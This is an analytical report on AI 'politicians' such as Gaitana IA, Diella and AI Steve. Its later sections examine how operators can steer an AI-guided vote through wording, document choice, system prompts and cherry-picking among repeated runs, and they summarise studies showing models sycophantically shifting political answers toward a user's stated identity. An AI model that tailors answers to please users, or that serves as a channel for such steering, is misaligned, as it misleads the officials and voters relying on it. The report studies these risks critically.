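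The campaign sought seats that Colombia reserves for Indigenous peoples, two in the Senate and one in the House of Representatives. Any voter can vote for these seats. The Registraduría, which runs the country's elections, told polling staff to offer each voter both the national and the Indigenous Senate ballot and let them pick one. Voting for Gaitana in the Senate race therefore meant not voting for a national list.

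Votes for the avatar went to two humans. El País' *Gaitana IA, la candidatura hecha con inteligencia artificial para ganar una curul* (2026) names them as Redondo, for the Senate, and Alba Luz Rincón, a sociologist from the Embera Katío people, for the House. KienyKe describes Rincón as an anthropologist and spells her name "Alba Rinco". The spelling looks like a mistake, because the newspapers that interviewed Redondo or covered the campaign at length mostly agree with El País.

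Redondo described the process to the news agency EFE, according to El Español's *Gaitana, la candidata indígena a las elecciones legislativas de Colombia* (2026). When Congress is about to vote on a bill, an operator uploads it to the platform. The AI summarises the bill in infographics and sends them to the community, whose members work out a position. The legislator then votes for that position. KienyKe adds that the platform would first serve people who had registered and passed an identity check. More than 10,000 users had registered by February, according to El Dínamo's *Una candidata creada con IA en Colombia busca un escaño indígena* (2026).

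Reports differ on how the community would reach its position. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race* describes a yes-or-no vote won by the side with more than 50 per cent. El Espectador's *El rostro detrás de Gaitana IA* (2026) states that the seat-holders could act only on the consensus the AI managed to "average". In Acosta's *‘Gaitana IA’* (2026), the project's co-founder, Natalia Aase, says at least 100 people had to approve a decision.

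These rules would produce different results. Suppose 3,000 users vote on a mining bill, and 400 want Redondo to support it while 2,600 want him to oppose it. He would oppose it under the majority rule, but if a position needs only 100 approvals, both qualify. Aase may have meant 100 as a minimum on top of a majority, which would make more sense, but Acosta's article doesn't explain how the number would work.

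Aase justified the 100 by saying that someone who wants to corrupt a decision might manipulate one person, but not a hundred people whose identities they don't know. This is a good argument against bribery, one of the project's main targets, but a weaker one against an organised group. A mining company or a trade union could ask a hundred of its own members to register under their real names and vote, and the identity check would not stop them because they would all be real people. The hundred would also have read the same summary of the bill, so an error in it could mislead them all.

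### How much would the AI decide?

Some reports described Gaitana as having far more power than its founders claimed. 최, writing for the South Korean outlet Dong-A, presented the campaign as the first officially recognised case of an AI in effect steering a human legislator's vote. La Tercera wrote in *La candidata hecha con IA que compite en las elecciones legislativas* (2026) that the most popular option would determine how "the AI" voted, then explained that no avatar would enter Congress.

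Aase told Acosta that humans were leading the project and that Gaitana was a "participatory AI", not a generative one. "It is not ChatGPT," she said, explaining that it organises what users provide. Redondo told EFE that the AI was a tool and not meant to replace people. They built the system, so their account deserves more weight than the headlines. That account makes Gaitana closer to AI Steve than to VIC.

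But organising is hard to separate from generating. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the example of a 200-page bill that Gaitana would turn into a few simple pictures with key facts. The software would select those facts and leave out almost everything else. If a health bill expanded rural clinics and cut a hospital subsidy, users who saw a picture of only one of these measures might vote differently from users who saw both.

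Redondo and Aase presented the platform as a digital form of an older practice. Acosta reports that men, women and young people in their Zenú community sit around tables to discuss matters such as women's health or local fishing until they agree. People at a table can object to a proposal and change it, which is harder with a yes-or-no vote on an infographic. In La República's *Podemos llegar al mundo* (2026), Redondo described a use of Gaitana that was closer to those discussions. A university had asked to use it with a group of trans sex workers in Bogotá who disagreed among themselves and had problems with their identity documents. He said that the tool helped them reach agreements, which the campaign would have turned into bills if it had won. This is his own account, but such a tool could plausibly work well for a small group with a shared problem.

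The campaign also planned to record each decision on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which makes it very difficult to change an old entry unnoticed. Residents could compare the entry for a bill with Redondo's vote in Congress to check whether he had kept his promise. Residents could not tell from the ledger whether the summary was fair or whether a group had signed up its members to swing the result. El País found it unclear how the campaign would guarantee the transparency of the voting system. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Redondo himself acknowledged that data security and the way the platform combined different opinions needed work.

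### Did Colombia refuse to register Gaitana?

El Español reports that Colombia's National Electoral Council (CNE) first rejected the proposal as unconstitutional and later approved a "hybrid" in which a human candidate would follow the platform's votes. 최 gives the same account, as does KienyKe, which attributes it to the Gaitana team. None of the three quotes or dates a CNE decision, so the story may rest entirely on what the team told journalists. El Español's account also differs from that of El Espectador, which reported as the campaign was starting that the electoral authorities had made no statement and that the candidacy was already registered.

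The Registraduría confirmed to the news agency AFP that the candidate was legally a human who campaigned through an AI platform, El Dínamo reports. This matches the ordinary definition in *Inscripción de Candidaturas* (2025), a guide by the Colombian election-observation group MOE. Under that definition, a candidate is a citizen put forward by a party, a group of citizens or, in some cases, an Indigenous organisation. El Espectador reports that Redondo qualified by collecting signatures.

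A first application in Gaitana's own name would not have met this definition, so the team's account is plausible. But as in Wyoming, resolving a dispute over who may stand for office would not settle whether a senator may promise to follow the votes cast on a platform.

In February 2026, the CNE (2026) was considering whether to revoke Rafael Samir Gómez Hoyos's registration as a candidate for the Indigenous House seat because he allegedly lacked the qualities the constitution requires of someone who represents Indigenous communities. That dispute was about a human's standing in his community. El País raised a similar question about Gaitana, which was competing with parties that had organised Indigenous voters for years.

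As in Brighton, voters in Colombia could choose the AI campaign by name, because the ballot carried the letters "IA". Acosta puts its total at under 3,000 votes, less than 2 per cent of those cast for the Indigenous seat. Redondo told La República that the campaign had once led in voting intention and finished fourth. He blamed traditional politicians and negative publicity, including claims about religion and about how much water AI consumes. With 20 Senate options, the campaign could have finished fourth with under 2 per cent only if the top three and any blank ballots took at least about two thirds of the vote.

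### When majorities contradict each other

Redondo told La República how Gaitana could help with a health reform. The president would invite citizens onto the platform, and Gaitana would gather their experiences, find the points they had in common and put these to a vote to produce a collective manifesto. The plan depends on the points people vote for being compatible.

They may not, even if every voter is perfectly consistent. Imagine a country whose budget balances today and which has no other spending to cut. Three voters answer three questions:

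| | Keep taxes as they are? | Spend more on hospitals? | Keep the budget balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |

Ana would keep hospital spending as it is to avoid higher taxes or borrowing. Ben would raise taxes to pay for better hospitals, and Carla would borrow the money. Each plan is workable, but two of the three want to spend more on hospitals, two oppose raising taxes, and two oppose borrowing. No plan can satisfy all three majorities. Political theorists call this a discursive dilemma. It would also arise with three groups of a thousand voters.

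An elected member who has promised to obey the majority must disobey one of these majorities. Ignoring the vote on borrowing gives Carla her plan, ignoring the vote on taxes gives Ben his, and ignoring the vote on hospitals gives Ana hers. Asking people to choose between the three complete plans doesn't help, because each plan gets one vote.

The member could take the questions in order and let the first two answers settle the third, but whoever sets the order would then decide the policy, even if they don't vote. If taxes and hospitals come first, the country keeps taxes as they are, spends more on hospitals and has to borrow. There is no money for the extra hospital spending if taxes and the balanced budget come first.

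Endacott was aware of the problem. He told The Independent that people who don't want to pay more tax have to understand that they can't have the National Health Service as they want it. That was why he proposed higher national insurance. He resolved the contradiction himself, as Ben would, before asking the validators. His choice may have been sensible, but he had promised to leave that sort of choice to constituents.

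A language model that summarised the three votes might write that residents want better hospitals, stable taxes and sound public finances. That would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a member decide how to vote on a budget. A more useful system would point out that these wishes conflict, explain what each option costs and ask people which of the three they would give up first. Software can put this second question to thousands of people in an afternoon, which a member with a small staff can't easily do. The answers might still tie, so someone would have to decide in advance what happens in that case.

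### Who takes part

EU Reporter says that Endacott wanted 5,000 creators and 5,000 validators. Brighton Pavilion had about 75,700 registered voters in 2023, so a full team of validators would have been under 7 per cent of the electorate. If a simple majority of replies decided the MP's vote, 2,501 validators, or about 3.3 per cent of the electorate, could have decided it when all 5,000 replied. If only 200 had answered the email in a given week, 101 would have been enough. The Independent, Desmarais and Smith mention no minimum number of replies.

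Endacott had promised to be "directed entirely" by his constituents through AI Steve, which left him little room to discount a lopsided result. An MP who has coffee with twenty pensioners can allow for the people who stayed at home, because the MP knows who came. Consulting small numbers of people is normal in politics. The coffee mornings in Rochdale were small and unrepresentative too, and Endacott could reasonably have answered that 101 people are more than most MPs consult before a vote.

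Volunteers also tend to differ from their neighbours. People who will score policies every week probably care more about politics than most, and may have more free time and stronger opinions. A campaign could reduce the problem by inviting a random sample of residents, or by giving more weight to groups with few validators. For either, the campaign would have to collect personal details and decide which differences between people matter.

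In Colombia, the people who used Gaitana were mainly of middle or high socioeconomic status, and poorer communities did not take it up. La República asked Redondo how the project had dealt with the many Colombians who lack internet access, and he said this was one of the big challenges it had failed to solve. An identity check and a blockchain can establish that a registered user voted once and that nobody altered the vote afterwards, but they do nothing for people who never register. If Redondo had won, he would have held a seat reserved for Indigenous peoples and taken instructions from whichever Colombians had the time and internet access to log in.

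## Did any other "AI politician" decide anything?

Most of the other systems that newspapers have called AI politicians never had a chance to make an official decision, because nobody who promised to use them won office. Diella, Albania's AI "minister", was in a different position because the prime minister who announced it was already in power and his government had contracts to award.

### Candidates who lost or never stood

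Kayser-Bril writes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the first attempt was probably Russian. In 2017 the YouTuber Evgeny Rodionov organised a petition to put Alisa, Yandex's virtual assistant, on the ballot for the 2018 presidential election. He announced on his website that an AI was running for president, but Kayser-Bril found no sign that he had tried to file the candidacy.

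SAM, a chatbot that a New Zealand team presented at about the same time, got no further. Its makers promised both "true representation" of people's wishes, as a delegate would, and "better policy for everyone", as a trustee would, but they never had to choose between the two. The team didn't rule out putting SAM up for office, but according to Kayser-Bril the project went quiet on social media after March 2018, when New Zealand's next general election was still two years away.

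Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a Tokyo suburb, in 2018 and campaigned with a robot's face. He promised to let an AI make the important decisions, six years before Miller did and more than four years before ChatGPT was released. At the time, the public had no software that could read a planning report and argue for a vote on it. Matsuda lost, so the AI never made those decisions. If he had won, it would have needed either very narrow questions or a lot of help from him.

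In 2023 a lawyer called Andrew Gray ran for the British Parliament in northern England. He said that Polis, a program that collects and groups opinions, would make him a "superhuman Member of Parliament". Endacott made a similar offer in Brighton a year later. Gray received 99 of about 36,000 votes.

Two parties have made an AI their leader rather than a candidate. Denmark's Synthetic Party has had a chatbot as its nominal leader since 2022, and Japan's Path to Rebirth announced an AI leader in 2025. Party leadership is not a public office. A leader may decide who gets campaign money or what goes into the manifesto, but these decisions bind no one outside the party. An AI leader would matter much more if members of parliament voted as it instructed, but the Synthetic Party has never had any MPs, and Path to Rebirth had none when it made its announcement.

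### What Albania's prime minister promised

In March 2023, Romania's government introduced Ion, an unelected system that it called the world's first AI councillor. Ion was supposed to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted, so it would only have given advice even if it had worked. The prime minister held a live "dialogue" with Ion that later turned out to be staged, Kayser-Bril writes, and by early 2025 its website no longer responded.

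Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, promised much more in September 2025. He said that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and that this would make tenders "100 per cent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *'Minister' generated by AI addresses Albania's legislature* (2025). At the time, the mayor of Tirana, a former close associate of Rama's, had been in pretrial detention for months on suspicion of corruption over public contracts.

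Rama later explained his reasoning in a New York Times interview, quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). He said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins" where people find it hard to treat one another completely fairly.

Kayser-Bril thinks the effect could be the opposite. An official who colludes with a bidder takes a risk, whereas someone who altered Diella's code or tampered with its training data could favour a company without leaving a trace. Rama's argument holds for the software, but the people who write its criteria and choose its data could still favour their relatives. Outsiders could look for tampering if they could see the criteria and rerun a decision. But a month after the announcement, the government had given no details of the training data, the code or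 the human supervision, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

### What the decree gave Diella

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September 2025. Article 2 of the decree, quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, made the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of Diella. Three days later a second decree named 16 ministers, all of them human. The Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet, *Council of Ministers*, mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported.

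So the decrees gave a power to Rama, who holds the office, and none to Diella. Nothing in Article 2 obliges him to accept a recommendation from Diella, or even to ask for one. Under Miller's plan, by contrast, the human would have been obliged to obey the software.

Albania's National Agency for Information Society built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). The operator is therefore a state agency, and one of the model providers is the company that closed Miller's account.

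### What Diella has done

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 recently issued documents carried its digital seal. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduces these figures from the government.

Diella's seal is the closest any of these systems has come to an official act. An official document with the seal has consequences for the person who needs it. But the seal shows where a document came from, and on a website for routine paperwork the contents usually come from an existing register, so the software has little to decide when a resident asks for a copy of a certificate.

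On 18 September 2025 Rama gave the floor in parliament to Diella, which had no vote there. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that he explained Diella was among his responsibilities under the decree, so the speech came out of his own speaking time. The screens showed a video of the avatar in traditional dress, and the speech included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that they then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

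A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. "Right now, Diella is just a chatbot," Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW. In late October, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children". According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2025), he meant AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament. Those 83 members are a majority, so if they voted as their assistants suggested, software would have far more influence over Albanian law than Diella's title has given it.

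There were also few rules for handing decisions to software. In December 2025 two Albanian civil-society organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), examined the laws and official guidance on AI. They found technical advice but no clear legal duties, and no mechanism for supervising a system or establishing who was responsible for it.

Diella was originally going to decide every tender, but a year later Rama himself described it more modestly. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, he called it an "instrument" that Albania had created to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

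### A lawsuit and a corruption investigation

Two disputes have kept Diella in the news, neither about a decision it made. In one, the actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government and Rama for €1 million. She accepts that she signed a contract for the assistant on e-Albania but says she never agreed to play a minister. She told Reuters that strangers now call her Diella and think she is in the government. Ta Nea reports that a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's case to go ahead.

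The other, more serious dispute concerns the agency that developed Diella, which by September 2026 was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation is unproven and concerns people, and it is not evidence that Diella chose the winners of any tender or that the software went wrong.

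It does bear on Rama's argument about cousins, though. He wanted to stop officials who might do favours from awarding contracts. If Diella ever ranks bids, the officials who maintain it will be able to do favours too, so their honesty will matter at least as much as that of the officials they replace.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out the clauses on Diella in both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any law provided for. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It published its reasons on 9 November, and 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* summarises them.

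The court held that it could not examine the substance of the complaint because the clauses concerned one person, Rama, and set no general rule that it could review in the abstract. It also found that the 39 members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers because they had not shown which of their own powers the president had taken.

Despite Diella's title of minister, the court said it is an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and that the decrees did not appoint it to the cabinet. It is not a ministry either, since it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own, according to the passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The constitutional tests for a minister, which the opposition had complained a program could not meet, therefore did not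 apply.

The court added in general remarks that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who legally holds the power always answers for what happens through the tool. Institutions must keep such tools under human supervision and be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*. If an Albanian official awards a contract because Diella ranked one bid first, the award is still the official's decision. It is less clear how firmly these remarks will bind the government, because the court made them in a case whose merits it had declined to examine.

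Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the substance of the case, because a minister has to be a physical person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also rejected the idea that presenting Diella as a minister was only a matter of image.

The dissenters have a point. The government's website called Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", according to Java News, so citizens had good reason to think it held an office. The majority's reasoning that the title had no legal effect also made the title very hard to challenge in court.

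The ruling describes Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, so it may well be sorting or checking bids, which could influence who wins. But Rama promised that Diella would make decisions, and neither DW's report nor the accounts of the ruling identify a tender that it decided.

### A super PAC "run by AI"

Griffiths (2026) reported in *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* that StarkFreedom, a new super PAC in New Hampshire, would run largely on AI. A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. StarkFreedom said it would use AI for research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations.

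Everything on that list is staff work. The activist Aaron Day founded StarkFreedom and set its aim, which is to punish the Republicans by helping minor-party candidates take votes from them. His strategy predates the software, since he ran for the Senate himself in 2016 and received nearly 18,000 votes in a race that the Republican, Kelly Ayotte, lost by 1,017. Day is also steering up to $2.5 million through the committee, according to Raw Story's *Spoiler campaigns deployed by political operative who cost the GOP in 2016* (2026), which relies on reporting by Semafor. Ballot Access News' *Aaron Day Organizes Stark Freedom PAC and Plans to Spend $2,500,000* (2026) lists the intended recipients, six Senate nominees of whom four are Libertarians and two are from the Constitution Party. Federal law requires such a committee to have a treasurer, who signs its financial reports, so a person is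 responsible for the spending even if a chatbot drafted the plan.

Day had already used AI in a lawsuit, which a judge decided. New Hampshire kept him off the 2026 Senate ballot because he had not registered to vote in the city where he lived. He sued without a lawyer. "My legal team was AI," he wrote to supporters, according to Connecticut Public's *Independent candidate gets preliminary win* (2026). NHPR's *Judge clears way for independent U.S. Senate candidate* (2026) reported that a federal judge ruled in his favour at the end of August, holding that a state cannot add voter registration to the US Constitution's qualifications for senator. Day later withdrew from the race.

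The ruling is also relevant to Miller's case, because Wyoming had asked him to confirm that he was a "qualified elector". It came after Wyoming's primary and does not bind courts there. It also would not have helped VIC, since a senator must be at least 30, have been a citizen for nine years and live in the state.

### The cases side by side

There is no evidence that any of the twelve systems below ever determined an official act. Young Colombians reportedly used an early version of Gaitana's platform to vote on local budgets, but they made those choices themselves. Diella is the only system that could determine an official act without an election, since Rama's government already has the power to award contracts.

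| Case | Promise | What the software did | Human in the post | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alisa, Russia, 2017 | Run for president | Worked as Yandex's assistant | None | No sign of a filing |
| SAM, New Zealand, 2017–18 | Represent people's wishes | Talked with the public | None | Inactive after March 2018 |
| Matsuda, Japan, 2018 | AI takes the important decisions | Supplied the campaign's image | Matsuda, if elected | Lost |
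| Synthetic Party, Denmark, from 2022 | Chatbot leads the party | Served as an emblem | No public office | No seats in parliament |
| Ion, Romania, 2023 | Summarise citizens' wishes | Appeared in a staged dialogue | Prime minister | Website stopped responding |
| Andrew Gray, England, 2023 | Polis guides an MP | Nothing in office | Gray, if elected | 99 votes |
| VIC, Wyoming, 2024 and 2026 | AI decides everything | Answered questions during the campaign | Victor or Landon Miller, if elected | Two defeats, one rejected application |
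| AI Steve, England, 2024 | Residents' scores decide votes | Talked with voters | Endacott, if elected | Lost |
| Path to Rebirth, Japan, 2025 | AI leads the party | Nothing in public office | No public office | No seats in parliament when announced |
| Diella, Albania, 2025 | AI decides all tenders | Answered queries, sealed documents | Rama | Court calls it a platform, not a minister |
| Gaitana IA, Colombia, 2026 | Users' votes decide | Organised users' views | Redondo and Rincón, if elected | Lost |
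| StarkFreedom, United States, 2026 | AI runs a super PAC | Research, drafting and campaign content | Day, in no public office | Day directs the money |

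## Who makes the decision when the human follows the machine?

In this version of the invented council vote on rezoning a residential block for shops, the councillor has promised to vote as her chatbot instructs, and her assistant is the operator.

### Seven steps from the motion to the vote

1. The operator chooses the question and its options. The council wrote the motion, but the assistant decides how to put it to the model. "Should the council approve this rezoning?" allows two answers. If the assistant adds a third option, to send the plan back for a smaller version, the model may pick that one, and the councillor would then probably vote against the motion in front of her.
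2. The operator chooses the documents, and their authors control what is in them. The assistant might upload the planning report, the developer's traffic study and forty emails from residents. Without the emails, the model has no complaints about parking to take into account. If the developer's consultants counted cars only on weekday mornings, the street will look quieter than it is on a Saturday.
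3. The operator chooses a model and version from those that providers offer. The provider can replace the model or close the account, as OpenAI did with Miller's. Another model might give a different answer to the same question, and so might next month's version of this one.
4. The operator writes the system prompt. An instruction to support local business points towards a yes, and one to protect quiet streets points towards a no. The provider also has some control here, because its training affects which instructions the model follows and how closely.
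5. The operator runs the model. Because the output is partly random, a second run can give the opposite answer. The assistant decides how many times to ask and which answer counts.
6. The operator reads the answer as a yes or a no. Suppose the model recommends approval if the developer adds twenty parking spaces, but the motion doesn't mention parking. The assistant could treat this as a yes with a suggestion attached, or as a no to the motion as it stands.
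7. The office-holder casts the vote. Only the councillor can do this, and she can still override the AI.

The councillor could do all of this herself, as Miller planned to. If she leaves it to her assistant, she takes no part in the first six steps and may receive only one word.

### Asking more than once

The effect of randomness is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model outputs yes in 60 per cent of runs with the same question, documents and system prompt. If the assistant runs it once, there is a 40 per cent chance that the councillor will vote no.

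The assistant could instead ask 21 times and go with the majority, which takes at least 11 yeses. If the runs are independent, the chance of a yes is:

P(yes) = Σ C(21, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.83, summed from k = 11 to k = 21

Here k is the number of yeses, and C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 21. With 101 runs, the chance of a yes rises to about 98 per cent.

Now suppose the assistant writes "commercial development" instead of "neighbourhood shops", and this lowers the share of yeses from 60 to 40 per cent. A single run now gives a no 60 per cent of the time, and a majority of 21 runs gives a no about 83 per cent of the time. Repetition makes the answer steadier under either wording, but it doesn't show which wording is fair, because all 21 runs use the same, possibly leading, question.

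An assistant who wants a particular result can also exploit the randomness. If the model outputs yes 60 per cent of the time, five runs have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of producing at least one no. The assistant could show the councillor one no and delete the other answers. Fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing every answer would make this much harder.

Real models often vary less than this example suggests. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put each question to each model 33 times, 12 of them with the answer options in reverse order. All 33 verdicts were the same in 82.7 per cent of question-model pairs. For questions like those, asking 21 times wastes money. Repeated asking matters more for close questions, and a rezoning that divides a council may well be one of them.

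Each of the 21 runs also needs its own conversation. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones, and that the size of the effect varies by model, release and system prompt. If the assistant worked through an evening's agenda in one chat, the vote on the rezoning could depend on what the model had just said about a bus lane.

### How wording and order change the answer

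Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, measured how much loaded words affect AI models' answers to political questions. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in a few contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and asked ten models each version five times. The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed models.

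Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 per cent. The councillor's assistant would need to be much more careful about wording with Luna than with the other two, but might not know this.

Building an assumption into the question moved answers by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for changing the terms alone. For example, a question about immigration might first mention either pressure on public services or migrants' contribution to economic growth. Part of the larger effect may come from models agreeing with the assumption rather than changing which policy they support.

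The rezoning question could begin with empty shopfronts elsewhere in the city or with residents who can't find a parking space. The ten topics didn't include local planning, and the effect of contested terms ranged from 0.28 points for immigration to 1.10 for the war in Gaza, so we can't say how large it would be for zoning. But the assistant might paste in the motion as written, and then the councillor who drafted it would control the wording and could learn which phrases tend to win her AI-guided colleague's vote.

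The order of the options can also change a model's choice. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used policy choices that 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil had made between pairs of proposals. They asked open-weight models to choose as each person would, then asked again with the two proposals in reverse order. This changed between 12.3 and 31.2 per cent of the models' choices.

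Other models are less affected by the order of the options. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, models preferred the first option by an average of only 2.1 percentage points, although gpt-5-mini shifted by up to 23.3 points towards the last option on some yes-or-no questions. An assistant can remove most of this effect by asking each question equally often in each order and discarding answers that change with the order.

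Some models also favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with 37,975 variations of questions. People tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, but the models leaned towards "no" in English, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which also found that the direction differs from model to model. A bias towards "no" counts against the shops if the question is "Should the council approve the rezoning?" and in favour of them if it is "Should the council reject the rezoning?" Asking both questions would expose the bias, because answering "no" to both is contradictory.

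### Political leanings, and who the model is told is asking

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to an AI-run candidacy. They told language models to vote for or against real parliamentary motions (2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain) and compared the results with the parties' votes. In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing and centre-left parties and least with conservative and far-right ones.

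The team gave the models only the part of each motion that called for action, leaving out the preambles because persuasive language in them could have influenced the vote. A councillor's assistant would also have to decide whether to include the opening paragraphs of a planning report.

Chen and colleagues then attributed each motion to different parties without changing its text. Most models supported a motion less often when it supposedly came from a right-wing party. The models were small or old, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-4o mini, so a current model might not vote this way. Still, removing the sponsors' names before asking a model how to vote seems a simple precaution.

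Newer models also lean left by default, but their answers shift readily when the user claims a political identity. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put American survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 per cent of the time. This fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose less, to between 85 and 93 per cent, when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

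The models seem to have already treated the unnamed person asking as someone who wanted a left-leaning answer. When asked which answer that person hoped to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. The models' own reports are weak evidence, but they fit the other results.

It is hard to present an AI as impartial if its political lean depends on the user. If the councillor's assistant mentions her party, the AI's answer may lean toward that party. The assistant may also reveal the party unintentionally. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) notes that saved instructions and a chatbot's memory of earlier sessions can supply such details. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) reported the same weakness in an earlier generation of models, when GPT-4o's answers during the election varied with the user's stated party.

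An operator can use the system prompt to give the AI a political lean. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave five models a political persona in the system prompt and scored their comments on policy dilemmas from far left to far right. In three of the five models, the persona explained between 20.7 and 24.9 per cent of the variation in the scores, more than anything the user revealed. Most of the rest came from differences between the dilemmas. An operator can therefore push the councillor's votes in one direction over a year but cannot dictate each vote.

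If an operator tells the model to vote as residents would, it may predict their choices badly. In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's Chilean data, the models matched a given person's choice between 51 and 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would get 50. On a smaller set of choices held back for testing, the models scored between 53 and 61 per cent. A simple ranking of the proposals by popularity scored 68. The ranking had the unfair advantage of using other people's actual answers, but a councillor could get those by running a survey.

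We can't predict from these leanings how a model would vote on the shops. The left and right don't divide as neatly over zoning as they do over immigration, and a left-leaning model could favour either the small businesses or the tenants upstairs.

### When the model finds its own documents

The assistant might let the model search the web instead of choosing the documents for it. This passes control to whoever publishes the pages the model can open, even though it seems more neutral.

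For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) invented 36,300 voter profiles during Japan's general election in February 2026 and asked five models with web search which party each voter should support. All five models steered voters with left-leaning policy positions to the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties were competing for the same voters.

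The researchers think access to sources was a large part of the reason, according to a summary by Stanford APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research centre. Major Japanese newspapers restrict what AI companies may read, while the Communist Party's site was open to them. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that the models often classified that site as independent journalism in a separate test with 30 web addresses.

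In the rezoning, the best account of the public hearing might be in the local newspaper, behind a paywall, while the developer has a free, well-organised website about the project's benefits. The model could then read the developer's version and miss the newspaper's without anyone tampering with anything. The assistant could check for this by reading the list of pages the model opened, if the software provides one.

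### How often people refuse the advice

Once the AI's answer reaches the councillor, only she can stop a bad decision, and to do that she has to notice it. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how readily people engage in "cognitive surrender", their term for accepting a chatbot's answers in place of one's own reasoning. Participants solved puzzles from a test of whether people think past their first intuition, either alone or with a chatbot they could choose to consult (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

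In an experiment with 359 people, a chatbot gave correct advice on some puzzles and wrong advice on others. Those who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. People without the chatbot got about 46 per cent of the puzzles right. With it, accuracy rose to 71 per cent when the advice was correct and fell to roughly 31 per cent when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

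The rate was far lower in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Members of the public switched to wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of cases, and people at West Point, the American military academy, in 3.9 per cent. The two experiments used different tasks and counted differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to participants answering first. But the councillor could easily write down how she would vote before she opened the chatbot's answer.

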